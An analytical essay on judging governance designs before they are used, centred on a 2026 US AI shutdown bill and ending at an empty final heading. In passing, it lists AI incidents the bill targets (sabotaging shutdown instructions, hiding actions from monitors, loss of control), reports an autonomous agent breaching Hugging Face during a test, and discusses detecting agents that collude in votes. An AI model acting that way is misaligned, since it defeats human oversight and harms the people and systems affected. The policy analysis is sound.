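# Assessing governance designs that have never been put into practice

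## What it means for a governance design to be untested

Governments, standards bodies and companies regularly write rules for a dangerous activity before anyone has seen those rules work. They have done so for nuclear weapons and failing banks, and more recently for artificial intelligence. An official judging such a plan has no results to look up, but can still ask what exactly its designers claim for it and what evidence could bear on each claim before the plan takes effect.

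One plan that has never been put into practice is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026. Companies that run the most expensive AI systems would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow a system down or shut it off. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

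### A halt order on paper

The written procedure is fairly complete. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended behavior that kills ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

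The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a proportionate response, up to full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident has occurred. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), warn users and confirm that it has obeyed. The department checks by audit or inspection. A company that objects has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in effect in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request is denied. A federal appeals court can review the order. A company that defies the order faces penalties of up to $20 million a day.

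A design like this is a governance architecture, meaning that it specifies which bodies hold which powers, what information passes between them and what happens when someone breaks a rule. Until someone operates it, it is also a conceptual design, one that exists only in words, diagrams or formal notation. An accurate diagram of the halt scheme could show the company, the department and the court as boxes, with arrows for reports, orders and petitions, but nobody could learn from it whether the overnight duty officer at DHS can tell a loss of control from a software fault.

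Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a different scheme, in which companies notify an agency within 24 hours and the agency coordinates containment. Ortega based the 24-hour deadline on existing practice. US nuclear regulators require notice within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours. The bill's deadline of 15 days is 15 times as long as Ortega's, and the bill doesn't explain it. No one has run a trial that could settle how quickly the government needs to know.

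### Law and evidence come apart

Evidential status is how far anyone has tested a design. Some designs rest on argument alone. Others have been examined on paper, or rehearsed by people who carried out the procedures before they had any force. A pilot goes further by putting the design into limited use, with real consequences, so that someone can evaluate the results. Designs in regular use have the highest evidential status. Legal status is a separate matter of how far the design binds anyone, and it ranges from a proposal, through voluntary guidance and standards, to a law or treaty.

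Governance designs often become law before anyone tests them in practice. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for the detailed rule, missed its statutory deadline and then aimed for September 2026. On November 10 the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The reporting duty has therefore been law for four years without being put into practice. CISA is part of DHS, and the halt scheme would run through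 the same agency.

The reverse happens too: the treaty banning nuclear tests is not in force, though its monitoring system has been operating for years.

Lieu and Moran's proposal is untested in the sense that nobody has tried the process it sets out, from incident report to determination, order, inspection and appeal. A government has already forced AI models offline by other means. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic withdrew two new models in June 2026 to comply with a federal directive against their use by foreign nationals. The directive relied on export control, and the block was temporary, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted.

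Legal status can also vary within a single document. Technical standards label some passages normative, meaning that anyone who claims to comply must follow them, and others informative, meaning that they only explain. An arrangement shown in a diagram is therefore binding only if it is part of the normative text. Statutes don't use these labels, but their provisions also differ in how binding they are. Under the halt bill, DHS would have to require companies to keep a shutdown capability, but it would only have to *consider* requiring a graduated set of responses, from throttling to shutdown, and its standards for how to shut a system down would be voluntary. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists the graduated framework among the things the bill would "establish", although the bill only requires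 DHS to consider it.

### Six things a proposer might be claiming

The claim that a design works can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another at all. The list below is a provisional, unofficial classification of these meanings, applied to the halt order.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | A line-by-line reading in which every serious incident leads to someone with the power to act | An incident that the scheme exists to catch but that its own definitions exclude |
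| Buildable | Companies stop a large deployed system on command, including copies on rented servers | Copies keep running, or hospitals and power grids that depend on the model fail with it |
| Operable by real staff | In unannounced exercises, duty officers reach a defensible decision from an incomplete report | Reports pile up unread, or officers disagree about what counts as an incident |
| Resistant to evasion | Lawyers and engineers whose job is to beat the scheme fail to do so | Companies relabel events or rearrange their business so that they have nothing to report |
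| Effective | Less harm than in comparable places or periods without the scheme | The harm is over before the order arrives, or users move to an equally dangerous system |
| Accepted as legitimate | Companies obey costly orders, courts uphold them, and the public tolerates the odd mistaken one | Companies defy the orders, or voters come to see them as political favors and punishments |

Coherence is the easiest claim to check, and the halt bill's coherence is already in doubt. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's office cites the breach as one of two incidents whose problems the bill addresses, but the bill may not cover it. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes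 incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) and covers only systems that a company offers to others. A lawyer could argue that an agent on another company's servers has left the test, but it would be harder to argue that an unreleased model was being offered to others.

The bill has smaller problems of the same kind. One supporter quoted by Lieu's office praises it for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but the emergency power begins only when the Secretary determines that an incident *has occurred*. Concealment counts as an incident, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for casualties. The rule requiring a shutdown capability is due 90 days after enactment, but the voluntary standards for shutting down are due after 180, so companies could be required to have the capability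 three months before the department publishes its view of a good one. Finding these problems required neither a budget nor an emergency, and the drafters could probably fix them quickly.

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is modest evidence that the scheme can be built. But it was the easy case, because the company controlled the models and chose to comply.

The cyber reporting law is the closest evidence on staffing, and it is discouraging. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that four years after the law passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. It was commenting on a different AI plan, which requires a federal evaluation before each release but lets developers go ahead if the evaluators miss their deadline. That requirement is effective only to the extent that the agency has the people and tools to keep up. The halt bill has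 the opposite default once an order is issued, because the model stays off if DHS does nothing. Before an order, a short-staffed department would miss problems.

Under Ortega's design, each company would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unacceptable threat, and would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in it. Ortega concedes in a footnote that a company could evade some reporting by making fewer claims. The agency could review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, as Ortega suggests, which would help but add to the agency's work. The halt bill avoids this problem by fixing the categories of incident in advance. However, its 15-day reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, which rewards companies for not looking hard for problems.

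There is no direct evidence yet on whether the scheme would reduce harm. As evidence of its legitimacy, the sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. But people who support that requirement in general may not accept it when the government shuts down a system they use at work.

### Why there is no track record to consult

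Waiting for results would be a very slow way to assess a halt scheme. If covered incidents occurred once every five years and DHS handled the first three perfectly, then after fifteen years a statistician using the usual 95% standard still could not rule out that the scheme fails more often than not. Even a scheme that fails 63% of the time would produce three successes in a row about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Showing by the same standard that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 consecutive successes, or nearly three centuries.

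Even an apparent success would be hard to interpret. If DHS stops a model and no disaster follows, the order may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. A drug trial uses a control group to distinguish such possibilities, but there is no second United States in which the same model was left running. Comparing the years before and after the law would help a little, though models change too quickly for the comparison to isolate the law's effect.

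The companies would also change their behavior in response to the exact wording of the rule. Before enactment, they have no reason to hide anything from a scheme that has no power over them, so a trial run at that stage measures cooperation that may not last. In the first years of enforcement, they would still be learning the rule's limits, so early results could look better than later ones.

Some designs cannot be tried on a small scale first. A treaty to halt dangerous AI development achieves little if three countries join but the leading developers are in a fourth, and no government is eager to bind its own companies first so that others can learn from the results. The halt bill does not need foreign signatures, but it would stop one company's model while a competitor abroad continues.

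Many proposers are left with evidence by analogy, which uses one field's record to support a similar design in another. Ortega supported every component of the incident regime this way, citing a counterpart in nuclear power, aviation or the life sciences for each, and then illustrated the whole regime with an imagined phishing attack. The design is detailed, but the evidence for it is still somewhere between argument and examination on paper.

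### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have for decades had a scale for how close a technology is to working in practice. Stan Sadin, a researcher at NASA, the US space agency, conceived the first technology readiness levels in 1974. NASA formally defined the seven levels in 1989 and expanded them to nine in the 1990s, according to its *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. At level 1, someone has an idea for using a scientific finding, such as a machine that makes electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen. GAO's *Appendix VIII*, a summary by Congress's audit office, puts laboratory demonstrations at around level 4. At level 9, the technology operates successfully in its intended environment, as hydrogen fuel cells did on the space shuttle. Chevrons, the saw-tooth edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which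 a NASA manager called almost meteoric.

Technology readiness levels measure the maturity of "a particular technology", in the words of the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. The table in that document has columns for hardware and software, but none for staff, courts or the people under the rule. This makes the scale hard to apply to governance, where it would be useful because a legislator could refuse to enact any scheme below, say, level 6.

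A device that passes a test in a vacuum chamber will behave much the same way in orbit, but an institution faces people who study it and adjust, for example by hiring lawyers. A halt order is also hard to test because it is meant for emergencies. Nobody can stage a real loss of control, with billions of dollars at stake and an angry company on the phone, to see how the department copes. On a readiness scale, the scheme would therefore stay at the level of exercises until its first real use, when it would jump to the top.

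NASA has a sensible convention that a major improvement to a device starts again at level 1 while the old version stays at level 9. Under the same rule, a bill could return to level 1 repeatedly, because bills change right up to the vote. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that three other federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models were before Congress in early December 2026. One was already a rewrite, and two relied on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that would check models with the government's approval. Institutions can also lose readiness, unlike fuel cell designs. According to SC Media, a shutdown of DHS was one of the causes of delay to the cyber reporting rule.

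Perhaps the worst defect of NASA's scale is that it gives a single number. The halt scheme might deserve a 7 for switching off a cooperative company's model and a 1 for deciding when to do it, and an average of 4 would describe neither. The useful part of NASA's idea is that assessors must state what was tested and in what setting. Someone assessing an institution has to do this separately for each of the six claims.

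### What five proposals for frontier AI take for granted

Assessors can at least list what would have to be true for an untested design to work. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, does this for five US proposals for governing the most advanced models: OpenAI's account of its own approach, a plan by three civil society groups called Zero Trust AI Governance, a paper by 24 scholars, a framework from four US senators, and California's bill SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It examines how each proposal answers why, what, who and how to govern, then identifies the assumptions behind the answers. One question it considers is whether the proposed mechanisms would achieve the proposal's aims.

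The five proposals had few techniques in common. Preventing model theft, watermarking AI output, tracing harms to their source and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power were each included in only two or three proposals. Identifying and tracking risks before they become harms was the most common technique, included in four. The proposals had more processes in common. All five depended on risk management frameworks or standards and on information sharing between developers, users and government. Four called for some way to monitor AI's effects and some way to enforce compliance, and three assumed a need for incident reporting frameworks.

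Many of these prerequisites were unfinished. Narayanan and colleagues found that incident reporting frameworks were neither standardized nor widely adopted, and that the monitoring infrastructure and root cause analysis that several techniques depend on were not fully developed for AI. Four of the five proposals assumed that government had enough technical talent. Four also assumed a working industry of outside auditors, despite research showing that auditors often lack independence and clear standards.

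This result is narrower than the question suggests. CSET did not judge the proposals' merit, and a blank in its tables means only that a proposal did not address the point. Agreement among the proposals is not evidence that they are right, because five groups of authors can share the same mistake. The exercise does provide a set of conditions that someone could check, and a warning that designs with different authors may all depend on the same missing auditors.

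SB-1047 was the only one of the five to assume a kill switch. It assumed both that developers could shut a model down completely and that companies renting out computing power could cut off a customer. Lieu and Moran's bill turns the first assumption into a legal duty but places no duty on computing providers as such. If a developer cannot or will not stop its own model, the government would have inspectors, fines and a lawsuit, but no second way to shut the model down.

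## The case for diagrams and conceptual models, and how to check them on paper

A diagram of the halt scheme would have shown that it places no duty on computing providers. Anyone drawing the diagram has to include the cloud company, because the model runs on its machines, and would then notice that no arrow runs from the department to that company. A reader of the bill can easily miss this gap because the text doesn't mention it.

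Defenders of conceptual work can make a strong case from examples like this one. A model on paper divides a problem into parts that different people can work on, as the OSI reference model did by splitting computer networking into seven layers. It can reveal a job that a design depends on but nobody does. It gives lawyers, engineers and officials common terms, and it can lead to predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. It is also inexpensive, because an agency can find faults in a drawing before it hires anyone or gives a company 90 days to comply.

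Common terms matter because an engineer and a lawyer may agree that an AI agent "can send email" when one means that it is able to and the other that it is allowed to. (An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools.) *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026), a thesis from the University of Groningen, separates what an agent is able to do from what its owner permits it to do. An agent with access to a company's email can write to any customer, but its owner must decide separately whether it may. When Buiting raised questions about permission with consultants at the IT services company CGI, they often turned them into technical ones, about where data sits or how to control a running system.

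### A model for structuring a debate

Some conceptual models are meant to organize a disagreement rather than to be enacted. The Knight First Amendment Institute published one in an essay on where to intervene against the harms of AI. One camp wants to govern AI models themselves, by testing them, filtering their outputs and restricting access to their weights, because a fix at the source carries over to later uses. Critics reply that this holds back useful applications and prevents little harm. The essay aims to structure this debate rather than settle it. According to the essay, people have no shared framework for comparing possible points of intervention, such as data, models, applications and policies.

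Under the framework proposed by the Knight First Amendment Institute, risk managers would start with a harm, map the technical and organizational parts that jointly produce it, and then look for where a change would help most. They often work in the opposite direction now, starting with a component, usually the model, then imagining something dangerous about it and tracing a path from there to harm. The institute uses Hurricane Katrina as an analogy. The broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure, which better levees don't repair, also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

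The essay also uses Mulligan and Nissenbaum's "handoff" model, which describes how a job changes when it passes from a person to a machine. Automating a decision may remove a prejudiced official and still produce unequal results in another way. A diagram that replaced the official's box with one marked "algorithm" would not show this.

The framework is not neutral. The essay openly describes many of the critics' arguments as compelling, and a map that includes professional training and office procedures will make a model-only policy look narrow before anyone has compared results. But supporters of model-level controls can use the map too. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, the essay's test case, they could argue that stopping a model from producing the images costs less than tracking down copies across thousands of websites. Both costs arise at places marked on the map,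 and someone could measure them. A conceptual model is adequate if both sides can state their case in it, which is much easier to establish than whether a policy works.

### How a drawing goes wrong

Vague labels are the easiest faults to spot. An arrow marked "oversight" from an agency to a company could mean the power to stop a product or the right to receive an annual letter. A box marked "independent review" may stand for a body with no staff, no budget and nobody to appoint its members. An arrow for orders may have no matching return arrow for reports on whether they were followed.

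Other faults appear only when systems interact. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. Both the device and the ferries had worked as designed, so an inspector looking at a diagram of either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

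### Leveson's method, step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find faults of this second sort. With older methods, analysts split a system into components, identify how each might fail and combine the probabilities. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, gives commands to a process and learns their effects from feedback. Air traffic controllers, for example, direct aircraft to keep them a minimum distance apart.

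The method suits governance because Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly enough to include regulation, insurance and the courts, and because an analyst can start while the design is still a rough concept.

The work has four steps. The analyst first lists the losses that matter to the people involved, then the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Reversing a hazard such as "aircraft come too close together" gives a constraint, in this case that aircraft must keep a minimum distance. The analyst then draws the control structure, with its controllers, commands (called control actions) and feedback.

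In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways:

- Nobody gives a command that safety requires.
- Someone gives a command that is unsafe.
- The right command comes too early or too late.
- The command stops too soon or stays in force too long.

The last step is to ask why any of these might happen. Often the controller has a mistaken picture of the process. The software on the Mars Polar Lander took false signals from the landing legs as proof of touchdown, so it shut down the descent engines too early, while the craft was still about 40 meters up. The analyst also asks how a correct command might have no effect.

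### A scheme with three boxes

Suppose a country adopts the following scheme. A developer may release an AI model once an accredited auditor, whom the developer hires and pays, certifies that it meets a safety standard. The auditor sends its report to an agency. After release, the developer reports incidents to the agency, which can order the developer to withdraw the model. The order ends when the auditor certifies that the developer has fixed the fault. The agency also accredits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. A diagram of this scheme has three boxes with arrows running both ways between each pair, and it looks complete.

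The two losses that matter here are harm to people and the loss of a service they depend on. The corresponding hazards are a model in public use that fails the standard and a model out of use that meets it. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because the analyst still has to define what unsafe means at this point.

*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives a sentence pattern for the commands, with slots for who acts, whether they give the command, the command itself, the circumstances and the hazard. Applying it to the withdrawal order gives these results.

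| Way of being unsafe | What happens | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agency gives no order while a released model fails the standard | Failing model in use |
| Wrongly given | The agency orders the withdrawal of a model that meets the standard | Sound model out of use |
| Badly timed | The agency gives the order weeks after it learns of a serious fault | Failing model in use |
| Stopped too soon or kept too long | The order ends before the fix works, or continues after it does | Failing model in use, or sound model out of use |

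Asking why each row might happen exposes several gaps.

The certificate covers the model that the auditor tested, but developers keep changing their models, and the scheme doesn't specify which changes require a new test. By June the public may be using a model quite different from the one certified in March, while the agency still has only the March report. The agency then gives no order because its information is out of date, even though everyone has followed the rules. Incident reports would update that information, but only after an incident. The drafters could list the changes that cancel a certificate, but they would then have to stop developers from splitting a large change into many small ones.

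At the end of an order, the auditor who certifies the fix is the one who passed the faulty model, and the developer is still paying that auditor. If the auditor's test method cannot detect the fault, the model can be released again with the fault still in it. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem on an aircraft whose lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned in 2013. A system of valves should have cleared the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system. The obvious remedy is to have a different auditor, or the agency's own testers, judge the fix, but someone would have to pay for that.

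Suppose the agency revokes an auditor's accreditation for careless work after the auditor has certified thirty models. If the certificates remain valid, thirty models stay in use based on tests that nobody trusts. If the certificates lapse, all thirty go offline at once, including the sound ones. The scheme has no rule for this. An official who fears a mass shutdown may put off revoking the accreditation, so the missing rule weakens the agency's power even before its first use.

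A correct order could also fail to take effect. Customers may hold copies of the model on their own machines, and the agency has no feedback on whether people have stopped using them.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They also teach and promote STPA, and their handbook deliberately omits references, so readers cannot check the claim there. The older methods in those comparisons are engineering techniques, so the result is weaker evidence for using STPA to analyze statutes.

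STPA has limits even when it is done well. The analyst decides what to include, and the handbook advises including what the designers have some control over. A foreign developer would then be left out of the diagram, although its models could cause the same losses. The analysis also doesn't show how often a gap will matter, or whether agency staff will read the incident reports. Of the six claims, STPA tests coherence directly. For operability and resistance to evasion, it produces scenarios that someone still has to test with real people.

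### Evaluating a design before anyone uses it

In design-science research, a researcher investigates a problem, designs an artefact to treat it (a program, a procedure or an architecture) and then evaluates the artefact. If nobody can use the artefact yet, the evaluation has to rely on indirect checks.

Buiting used this approach to design an architecture for deciding what AI agents may do inside a company. Through interviews with thirteen practitioners at CGI and a literature review, Buiting identified five gaps, one of which was that companies had no set process for reviewing an agent's permissions once it was running. To address these gaps, the architecture has staff perform four functions: set the outer limits of what an agent could ever do; sort actions into permitted, prohibited and needing approval; specify how to monitor the agent; and review all this when circumstances change. Staff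 also define in advance which changes trigger a review, a step missing from the three-box scheme.

Buiting then ran three checks. One applied the idea to a realistic case, a plan by another Groningen student for four agents to help with CGI's documentation. After seeing an early outline of Buiting's work, the student added rollback and review controls to the plan. Buiting later added a boundary for each agent and the three categories of action. The exercise showed that the idea raises useful questions about a real proposal. It did not show that the architecture works, because nobody applied the full version, the agents were not yet fully operational, and Buiting, who designed the architecture, did much of the work of applying it.

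Another check was to consult practitioners. Six answered a questionnaire and three joined a discussion, which had time for only a shortened account of the model. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their familiarity with AI agents at 4.8 on average and the readiness of current processes to govern them at 2.7. One participant said that such a framework "should have been created three years ago." These responses suggest that the problem is real, but none of the five scored questions was about Buiting's solution.

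For the remaining check, which was the most informative, Buiting listed nine functions that the company would need around the architecture and looked for each at CGI. Six existed in part. The three closest to the agents were absent: specifying what an agent may do, monitoring whether it keeps to that specification, and approving its authority. CGI employed people in related roles, but none was responsible for these functions. This is the best evidence in the thesis that a conceptual model can reveal a function no one performs.

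The result is also evidence on whether real staff could operate the design, and for now it is unfavorable. Buiting treats it as a diagnosis of what a company must set up first, which is reasonable because an early check is meant to find such gaps. But if existing functions count in the design's favor and missing ones count as a useful diagnosis, the design can't fail the check. A harder check would have two teams separately use the architecture to write permissions for the same agent. If they disagreed about most of the actions, the design would need more work, however well it fitted the organization.

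Buiting acknowledges that there is no evidence yet on whether the review process would keep working under pressure, whether the records would stay useful through repeated revisions, or whether the benefits would justify the overhead.

### What recent papers say about their own status

Several other papers from 2026 propose architectures for governing AI agents, also with little evidence from use. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules must take account of an agent's whole sequence of actions. For example, reading a database and sending an email outside the company may each be harmless, but doing one after the other could leak secrets. They say their contribution is conceptual and that they present no implementation or experimental results.

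*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a layer that would question an AI system's goal before the system pursues it. Chang reports no empirical validation and calls the architecture's effectiveness "a claim, not a demonstration." The paper discusses eight cases, from social media to Odysseus tied to the mast, as qualitative stress tests, but Chang also used them to work out what the layer should contain, so it is unsurprising that the layer covers them.

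For *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) built and tested software for the component that decides whether an agent may act. In every trial, delegation reduced an agent's authority as the design requires, and the records were good enough to reconstruct the decisions. Each decision took a few millionths of a second. Tallam argues for the architecture's main guarantees but doesn't formally prove them, and leaves a test of the whole system on a live benchmark for later.

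*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) presents software that records how an agent system is set up and traces what a change would affect. The software handled configurations from three commonly used agent frameworks, and Quessadda-Vial limits the conclusions to "the evaluated scope." Quessadda-Vial also gives a mathematical argument that, under the model's assumptions, the tracing always stops and gives a single answer.

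*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes the most ambitious design. AI agents with different owners would vote on rules, software would enforce the rules on a public blockchain, and humans would judge violations. Ruan and Zhang describe all their claims as "pre-registered hypotheses, not measured results." When they published in April, their main experiment, with 200 simulated agents, was still in progress. They had finished only feasibility runs with five agents and mock contracts.

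| Work | Evidence so far | Claims it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Buiting | Three checks, mostly at one company | Coherent; operable by real staff, unfavorably for now |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Formal definitions and worked examples | Coherent |
| Chang | Eight cases that also shaped the design | Coherent, weakly |
| Tallam | The author's tests of one component | Coherent; buildable, for that component |
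| Quessadda-Vial | The author's software and a mathematical argument | Coherent; buildable, for three frameworks |
| Ruan and Zhang | Feasibility runs with five agents | Buildable, at toy scale |

None of this evidence shows that a design reduces harm or that the people it governs would accept it. Claims about evasion rest only on argument. Tallam, for instance, traces seven threats through five workflows on paper but reports no attack on a complete system. Tests by a design's own author are also limited, because even an honest author who overlooked a kind of misuse when designing the software will probably overlook it again when writing the tests.

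### When a neat diagram looks like a finished design

Critics of conceptual models object that a tidy picture makes a design look more settled than it is, because a court that has sat for two centuries and an inspectorate that nobody has founded get the same kind of box. Even careful authors can give this impression. Ruan and Zhang include a table comparing AgentCity with ten earlier systems, which gives its maximum scale as 1,000 agents, near the top of the list, although that is only the scale they planned to test. They also write "Our results suggest" when the paper has no results beyond the feasibility runs. Their clear statement that everything is still a hypothesis comes near the end, in the list of limitations.

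The objection is a good one, but designers can meet it without giving up diagrams by labelling the evidential status of each part. The labels should preferably go inside the picture, because people copy pictures into slides without their captions. Solid outlines could mark bodies that exist and dashed outlines those that don't. Three of Buiting's nine functions would then have dashed outlines at CGI, and a manager could quickly see which ones still had to be set up. Labels help readers who want to know how far a design has progressed, but they will do less to restrain an official who adopts a plan mainly to have one.

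Designers can also publish their test plan in advance, including the results that would count against them. Ruan and Zhang set a good example with their main experiment, which has 23 hypotheses, each with a result that would refute it. They predict that agents under the full scheme will complete at least eight of ten project milestones, and they will count less than half as a failure. They also plan to test whether governance is needed at all, which few designers of institutions do. They predict that agents with no governance will complete less than 40% of the milestones, and if those agents complete more than 60%, they will conclude that governance was not needed.

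The plan still leaves Ruan and Zhang some discretion. A completion rate between 50% and 80% would neither confirm nor refute the main prediction, and they had not yet chosen the language model for the agents. Fixed rules replace the human judges, so even a complete success would reveal little about how real judges would behave.

Publication also lets outside readers check the arithmetic. One hypothesis is that the scheme will detect at least 80% of the groups of agents that collude in votes. The plan allows ten runs, each scored yes or no, and requires a result that a detector with a 50% chance of success in each run would produce less than 0.83% of the time. Such a detector would succeed in at least nine runs about 1.07% of the time (11 chances in 1,024), so only ten successes out of ten would pass. But a detector that catches 80% of the groups would succeed in all ten runs only about 11%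 of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), not the 55% that Ruan and Zhang give. They expect the detector to do better than 80% against the simple collusion they simulate, but even one that catches 90% would pass only about 35% of the time. With thirty runs, a detector that catches 80% would pass about 87% of the time.

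## The case for requiring working implementations before a standard

Tallam and Quessadda-Vial each tested software they had written for their own designs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of volunteers that writes many of the Internet's technical standards, requires more than that. Before it gives a specification its highest label, at least two groups must have built it separately, and their programs must work together. On this view, a committee's approval cannot replace the authority a specification gains when people build and use it.

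Authors who build from their own text can fill a gap without noticing it, because they know what they meant. Someone who has only the text will get stuck at the gap or guess, and two people may guess differently. Huston (2021) explains in *Running Code* that the specification had to be complete enough for a reader with no other information to build a working product that would connect cleanly with anyone else's.

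### A network designed on paper

In the 1970s each computer manufacturer had its own networking system, so a company that bought one manufacturer's mainframe also had to buy that manufacturer's terminals and printers. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write common standards that any manufacturer could follow. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, tells the history of the resulting project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its chairman, the database expert Charles Bachman, began with a reference model that divided networking into seven layers. Copper cables and other physical media belonged to layer 1, the transport of data to layer 4, and applications such as email to layer 7. Committees would then write each layer's protocols, the detailed rules by which computers exchange messages.

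A proposed standard went through four stages, each of them a document: working draft, draft proposed international standard, draft international standard and international standard. Computer engineers on the committees wanted each packet of data to travel independently, like a letter, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, like a call. They couldn't agree, so they included options for both. According to Huston, the transport standard ended up with two incompatible technologies, so two manufacturers could both follow it and still make equipment that couldn't connect.

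ISO published the OSI reference model in 1984. By then IBM, Digital and Honeywell had invested heavily in OSI, and the European Economic Community and many national governments supported it. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers starting in August 1990. This mandate went well beyond what the evidence for OSI supported. Huston recalls that vendors helped public agencies write stock excuses for why the policy suited others but not the agencies themselves.

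The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, had meanwhile paid for an alternative. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP in 1974. ARPA subsidized its inclusion in Unix, an operating system popular at universities, and from January 1983 its contractors had to use TCP/IP to stay connected to the agency's network. Anyone could implement TCP/IP for free, whereas ISO charged for each paper copy of its standards. An IBM engineer in France told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate, but TCP/IP was "free, available, you just have to load it."

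By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the standard in practice and the OSI project was over. Network engineers still use the vocabulary of the OSI reference model when they talk about "layer 2 switches" and "layer 7 attacks", and textbooks still teach its seven layers. A conceptual model can evidently remain useful for sorting problems after the system it was meant for has failed.

The IETF's motto dates from the end of this contest. In 1992 the Internet's own architecture board, worried that addresses would run out, recommended building on one of OSI's protocols. Hundreds of engineers protested and replaced their leaders. At the IETF's meeting that July, Dave Clark of MIT said its members rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code."

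### Whether TCP/IP won on merit

TCP/IP may also have won because it came first. A network becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so an early lead can grow until a better newcomer cannot catch up. Maathuis and Smit, in *The Battle Between Standards*, weigh this explanation against the possibility that buyers judged TCP/IP to be better. They use a strict test from the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who count an early lead as harmful only if people passed over a better alternative they knew about and could have had.

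Expert opinion at the time was mixed. Paulina Borsook reported in the trade magazine *Data Communications* in 1987 that different versions of TCP/IP software did not always work together. William Stallings wrote in the same magazine in 1988 that TCP/IP's programs for email, file transfer and remote access were years behind their OSI counterparts. But Daniel Karrenberg, who ran a European network of Unix users, called TCP/IP the only usable open option for the moment, because OSI still lacked graphics, remote file access and network management.

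On this evidence TCP/IP was the poorer design in some respects, but much of OSI wasn't yet available to choose. That favors the running-code view. However, TCP/IP was running partly because ARPA had paid for it, and the US National Science Foundation extended TCP/IP's lead in 1985 by requiring it at universities that took the foundation's money for an Internet connection. Governments mandated both systems, but the TCP/IP mandates came with free, working software, while the OSI mandate led to many excuses. A single contest can't separate the effect of working code from the effects of price and a head start, but it suggests that a mandate is weak without usable software.

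Requiring evidence first can also prevent anyone from gathering it. In 1975 Cerf and his colleagues submitted an earlier protocol, based on independent packets, to the international standards committee for telephony. The committee rejected it as too risky and untested. Telephone engineers dominated the committee, and their employers had existing revenue to protect. Closely related ideas went into TCP/IP, and nobody would have learned how well they worked if ARPA had rejected them for the same reasons.

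Supporters of requiring running code can reply that they want people to build untested designs and object only to calling them standards too early. That is a good reply for software, which a few researchers can build with a grant. It is less helpful for the halt scheme, which researchers can't test privately on a small scale because it depends on the Department of Homeland Security having the power to switch off a company's model.

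### Three levels, then two

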